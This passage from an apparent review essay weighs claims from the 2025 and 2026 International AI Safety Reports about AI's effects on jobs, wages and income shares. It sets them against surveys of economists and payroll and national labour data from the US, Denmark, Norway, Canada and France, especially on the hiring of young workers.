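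Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the most recent version of the case for delay. All three contributed to the 2025 Report. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI might find drugs faster, but clinical trials could still take years. They ask how regulators could speed up trials, whereas many people who make this argument treat the delay as fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), argued that in safety-critical areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

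The newer essay announces a research organisation and gives no estimates for jobs or wages, but it shows that a person can expect rapid progress in AI and still expect a slow effect on work. The 2025 Report obscures this possibility by contrasting "some" economists with "others".

### Who receives the income

The 2025 Report says that AI automation is likely to increase inequality by moving income from workers to owners of capital. Suppose a firm with $100 of sales and $60 in wages replaces half of its labour with AI that costs $10. Workers now receive $30, the AI company receives $10, and the firm saves $20. Customers get much of that $20 if competitors do the same and prices fall, but the firm's owners keep it if they have few competitors. For this reason, the report also warns that AI could help create "superstar" firms that capture a large share of profits.

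Globally, labour's share of income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and the top 10% of earners typically receive most of the income from capital. Nearly all of the fall in labour's share came before generative AI, and economists also attribute it to trade, weaker unions and market power. The fall shows that income can shift from labour to capital for decades, but it doesn't show how much AI will add to that shift.

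Economists on both sides of the dispute expect labour's share of income to fall. Acemoglu expects only a small fall because he calculates that AI will affect less than 5% of the economy's tasks in ten years. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, the share starts at 66% and declines slightly while wages keep rising. After full automation, a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, workers receive one eleventh of all income, and their share keeps shrinking as capital accumulates.

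Pascual Restrepo, who developed much of the task-based theory of automation with Acemoglu, reaches a similar conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed*, a 2025 chapter that the 2026 Report cites. In his model of an economy with AGI, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

Workers' total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If total income doubles while the labour share drops from 60% to 45%, workers as a group earn 50% more. The report's claim therefore holds in direction on several trajectories, but the harm varies greatly between them. The harm also depends on who owns the capital, which governments can influence through taxes and transfers.

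### How opinion moved in 2026

The 2026 Report describes a split between economists who expect new jobs to offset job losses and others who think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. A large survey now gives some answers about how many economists hold each view and whether they disagree about AI or about the economy.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI professionals, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists. Respondents assigned probabilities to three levels of AI capability in 2030. On average, the economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress, where "rapid" meant AI that surpasses people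 at most cognitive and physical tasks.

They then forecast the US economy under each. The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s without any assumption about AI, and by 3.5% assuming rapid progress. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 58.3% by 2050 without any assumption about AI, and to 55% under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall under rapid progress, or about ten million jobs, to AI.

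Those effects are large, but far smaller than in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where the economy grows 18% a year. Part of the gap comes from the difference between AI that beats people at most tasks and AI that can do all of them, which matters a great deal in Korinek and Suh's model. The economists also gave practical reasons, mainly that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The AI professionals' median forecast for growth under rapid progress was higher, at 5.3%, and some expected well over 10%.

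Karger and colleagues' survey also suggests that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes comes from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist now at METR, had argued that the disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will improve. The 2025 Report lists the speed of AI progress first among its reasons for the dispute, but on this evidence it should have put economic effects first. Those effects include adoption, because the survey's scenarios specified what AI could do and left respondents to judge how widely firms would use it.

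In July 2026, economists from both camps signed the same letter, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It lists Korinek, Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ajay Agrawal as organisers and more than 200 economists and AI researchers as signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Acemoglu, Michael Spence, Joseph Stiglitz, Jason Furman and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke signed it, and Newsday reports that Bengio did too.

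The letter says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement as a risk. The letter is only four sentences long and gives no probabilities. Signatories agree that the possibility deserves preparation, but they need not expect it to happen. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed, called the letter too weak because it gives governments no principle to follow.

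Korinek, who was by then on leave at the AI company Anthropic, went further in his own statement. He said societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

Acemoglu has also changed his view, though not as much. In an interview for *AI's Economic Reckoning*, a Washington Post newsletter (Guggenheim 2026), he said that the acceleration in AI around the end of 2025 had surprised him, and that agents had become much better at coding and simple cognitive tasks. He still thought it unrealistic that agents would do 40% or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, a claim he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But he now thought AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years, and that the disruption would be huge. The newsletter summarised this as 10% job displacement, which is a stronger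 claim than his, because people may keep jobs that AI can do.

Ten per cent is about twice the 4.6% in his 2024 paper. With the same cost saving, it would raise productivity by about 1.4% over the decade.

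## What labour-market data have shown since January 2025

Three figures in the 2025 Report serve as a baseline. More than 24% of US workers were using generative AI every week. The share of US businesses using AI ranged from 1.4% to 18.1%, depending on the sector. Of the firms using AI, 5% reported a change in employment.

### How many people and firms use AI

Use has grown since then, but the newer surveys mostly use different questions, so comparing their figures directly with the older ones would be misleading. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults had adopted language models at work by the summer of 2025, and another from late 2024 that found weekly use at work was 23%. Adoption doesn't necessarily mean weekly use, so these figures don't show that use doubled.

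The surveys of firms are even harder to compare. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, including firms that were only experimenting. Among firms with 500 or more employees, the share was above 80%. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that 12% of Canadian businesses used AI in 2024–25.

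Much of that gap probably arises because the surveys asked different questions. The Canadian survey asked about AI used to produce goods or deliver services, while French firms mostly use it in support functions. French firms don't seem to be unusually heavy users of AI either. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?*, found that they reported less use than their peers in a European Central Bank survey of 4,968 firms in 12 countries. The safest evidence of growth comes from the Canadian series alone, which doubled from 6% in a year.

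Few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. About 6% of the Canadian businesses using it said they had reduced employment as a result, the same share as a year earlier. In France, 31% of the firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains, and Genre and Parpais found that firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

The 2025 Report's warning about severe disruption depended partly on AI agents becoming able to complete long tasks unsupervised, and by late 2026 they can do so for much software work. The October 2025 Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that the best agents at the time had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person just over two hours. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November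 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They analyse records from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six US workers. The paper's latest version (2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using scores from *GPTs Are GPTs*, and track employment in each group since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

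Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

The study's headline figure of 19% combines these two changes. If exposed and less exposed occupations had each employed 100 young people in November 2022, they would employ 89 and 110 respectively by June 2026. Employment in the exposed occupations would then be about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

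The 19% figure is a relative decline, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nursing aide instead, employment falls in the more exposed group and rises in the less exposed one, but total employment stays the same. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

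The study's successive headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are not directly comparable because the calculation changed before the third. The first two versions, from August and November 2025, compared exposed and less exposed young workers after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer. The 19% figure does not include this adjustment. On the newer measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

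Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices. They also improved how they match job titles to occupations, which made the firm-adjusted estimates more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. Those estimates still point towards a decline for young exposed workers, but their precision varies between samples. The 16% figure is therefore less certain than it seemed in November 2025.

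Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young workers in exposed occupations. The rate at which these workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for other young workers. Because this is not displacement, the 2025 Report's evidence on the harm of losing a job may not apply well to people who struggle to get a first one.

Base pay changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew somewhat more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, but this was true of older workers too. Starting pay for young recruits was not obviously related to exposure. This may be because employers are slow to change wages, or because AI raises the value of some workers' skills while lowering that of others. The records also leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

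The most direct evidence of AI's involvement comes from how people use it. The economists used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. It did not fall similarly where AI mostly complemented workers, and for workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where use was more complementary.

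The largest weakness is that national data show a much smaller gap. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it fell by only 2.2 points, which isn't distinguishable from zero. ADP's sample contains too many large firms and no new ones, because it follows a fixed set of firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, attribute part of the difference to recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Even so, 19% is probably too high for the whole country.

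### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers in Denmark have tested this more directly, because they know which workers use AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and about 8% of workers had new tasks because of chatbots. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were very useful. They also cover people who already had jobs, so they are less informative about people firms decided not to hire.

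Norwegian data run to a later date and cover everyone employed in the private sector. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernaes and Kostøl, 2026) found that employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026, a far smaller difference than the American one.

The British evidence is closer to the Stanford result. The 2026 Report cites a study by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, who compared firms whose staff were more and less exposed to language models. The more exposed firms cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior jobs by 5.8%, and became less likely to advertise vacancies. The losses were again concentrated among junior staff, but this study also relies on exposure and doesn't establish that the firms used AI to replace anyone.

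If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the official US household survey. They studied 22–25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years. The season matters because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work.

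Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment, whether they compared the graduates with graduates in earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't searching for one. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

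This contradicts the Stanford study less directly than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, but not in an exposed occupation. The household survey is also small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they divided young workers by occupation. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden jump in graduate unemployment, but it can't rule out a moderate effect, or one on the kind of work graduates get.

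French data fit the pattern of weak hiring without mass layoffs. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily perform or assist. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

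In Canada, employment has grown more slowly for young people whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette, using the same kind of exposure and complementarity scores as the IMF, found that employment of people aged 15–29 grew by about 5% between November 2022 and December 2025, half as much as for those aged 30–49. Differences between exposure groups were not statistically significant in either age group. Coding jobs may be an exception, since employment in them stagnated for people under 30 but grew for those aged 30–49.

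A newer Statistics Canada study, from November 2026, also found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. But if hiring is falling even in jobs with little exposure to AI, something else must be responsible for much of the decline.

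National totals look weak in places but show no collapse. US unemployment was 4.1% in July 2026. Employers shed 23,000 jobs that month, but the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* attributes much of the loss to a quirk in the seasonal adjustment for teachers, and Fox Business' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in July* (2026) mentions inflation and uncertainty about the Iran war. Average hourly pay rose 3.2% over the year, less than prices did. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

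### What else could explain weak youth hiring

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, blame interest rates for the decline in the Stanford data. The US Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs rise. In *The Trouble with Timing* (2026), they point out that almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, when ChatGPT was seven months old and few firms had reorganised their work around it. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they also place the turning point months before ChatGPT's release.

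Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept part of this. When they adjust for changes at each firm, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, so they think other factors caused at least some of the earlier fall. They don't think interest rates explain the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity only narrows the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

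That adjustment may miss the effect of higher interest rates on software companies, because the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. A better reply to the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

Another explanation is that the pandemic hiring boom ended. Office jobs, many of them exposed to AI, did unusually well in 2020, so some later decline was likely even without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) argues that firms now do little hiring and little firing, which is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. This may affect exposed occupations more because many require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later.

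The Stanford economists found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points during the boom, between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom's gains by November 2022, and the other 17 came later. The gap between the most and least exposed jobs remains when the economists exclude technology firms or computer occupations, and a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree. The end of the boom can therefore explain the decline up to late 2022, but it explains the decline since then poorly.

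Some trends also began before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Frank and colleagues that found jobs exposed to AI deteriorating earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that part of the fall in early-career hiring found by another economist, Tucker, may also predate ChatGPT. Because of these trends, the Stanford team calls its results descriptive rather than causal.

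Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When the economists adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from about 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8, which isn't distinguishable from zero. Perhaps school closures left young graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason. A counterargument is that AI is best at textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. Both explanations are plausible, and these data can't show which is right.

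Remote work may also matter, since junior staff are harder to train at a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million hiring records in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the effect of AI exposure largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. The Stanford team tried to reproduce the analysis with ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young recruits. The team suspects the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. But Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment rose more in occupations that allow remote work.

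AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some US occupations since 2024. The link with automation and the gap's continued widening are hard to explain otherwise. How much of the 19% AI caused is unknown, and the results from Canada and Norway suggest the effect does not yet extend to all rich countries.

### How later editions changed the account

The October 2025 Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* discussed jobs only briefly. It reported that knowledge workers had adopted AI widely, especially for coding, but that overall employment and wages had changed little. This answered a question the first edition had left open, although only for the period up to then.

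The 2026 Report kept that conclusion for overall employment and added early signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations. It cited the Stanford and British results alongside studies from Denmark and the United States that found no overall effect. Weaker demand for junior workers doesn't contradict the experiments in which novices gained most from AI, because those novices already had jobs. Firms may need fewer novices if AI helps each one work like an experienced colleague.

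The table compares the 2025 Report's main claims with the latest data. Its strongest warnings applied only if AI became much more capable, so "not seen so far" for employment and wages does not refute the report.

| Subject | Claim in the 2025 Report | Latest data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | Firms and workers are taking up AI quickly but unevenly | Business use in Canada doubled in a year; in France, large firms use generative AI more than small ones | Supported |
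| Total employment | Much more capable AI would probably cost many workers their jobs | Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss in US payrolls up to June 2026 | Not seen so far |
| Wages | Rapid progress could bring sudden wage declines | Base pay has changed little with exposure in the US payroll data | Not seen so far |
| Young workers | Novices often gain most from AI, which could narrow gaps within occupations | US employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs is 19% below the level needed to keep pace, with no matching gain in base pay | Not seen so far |
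| New jobs | New work could offset some or all of the losses | Some Danish workers have new tasks, but the employment studies don't count jobs that AI created | Untested |
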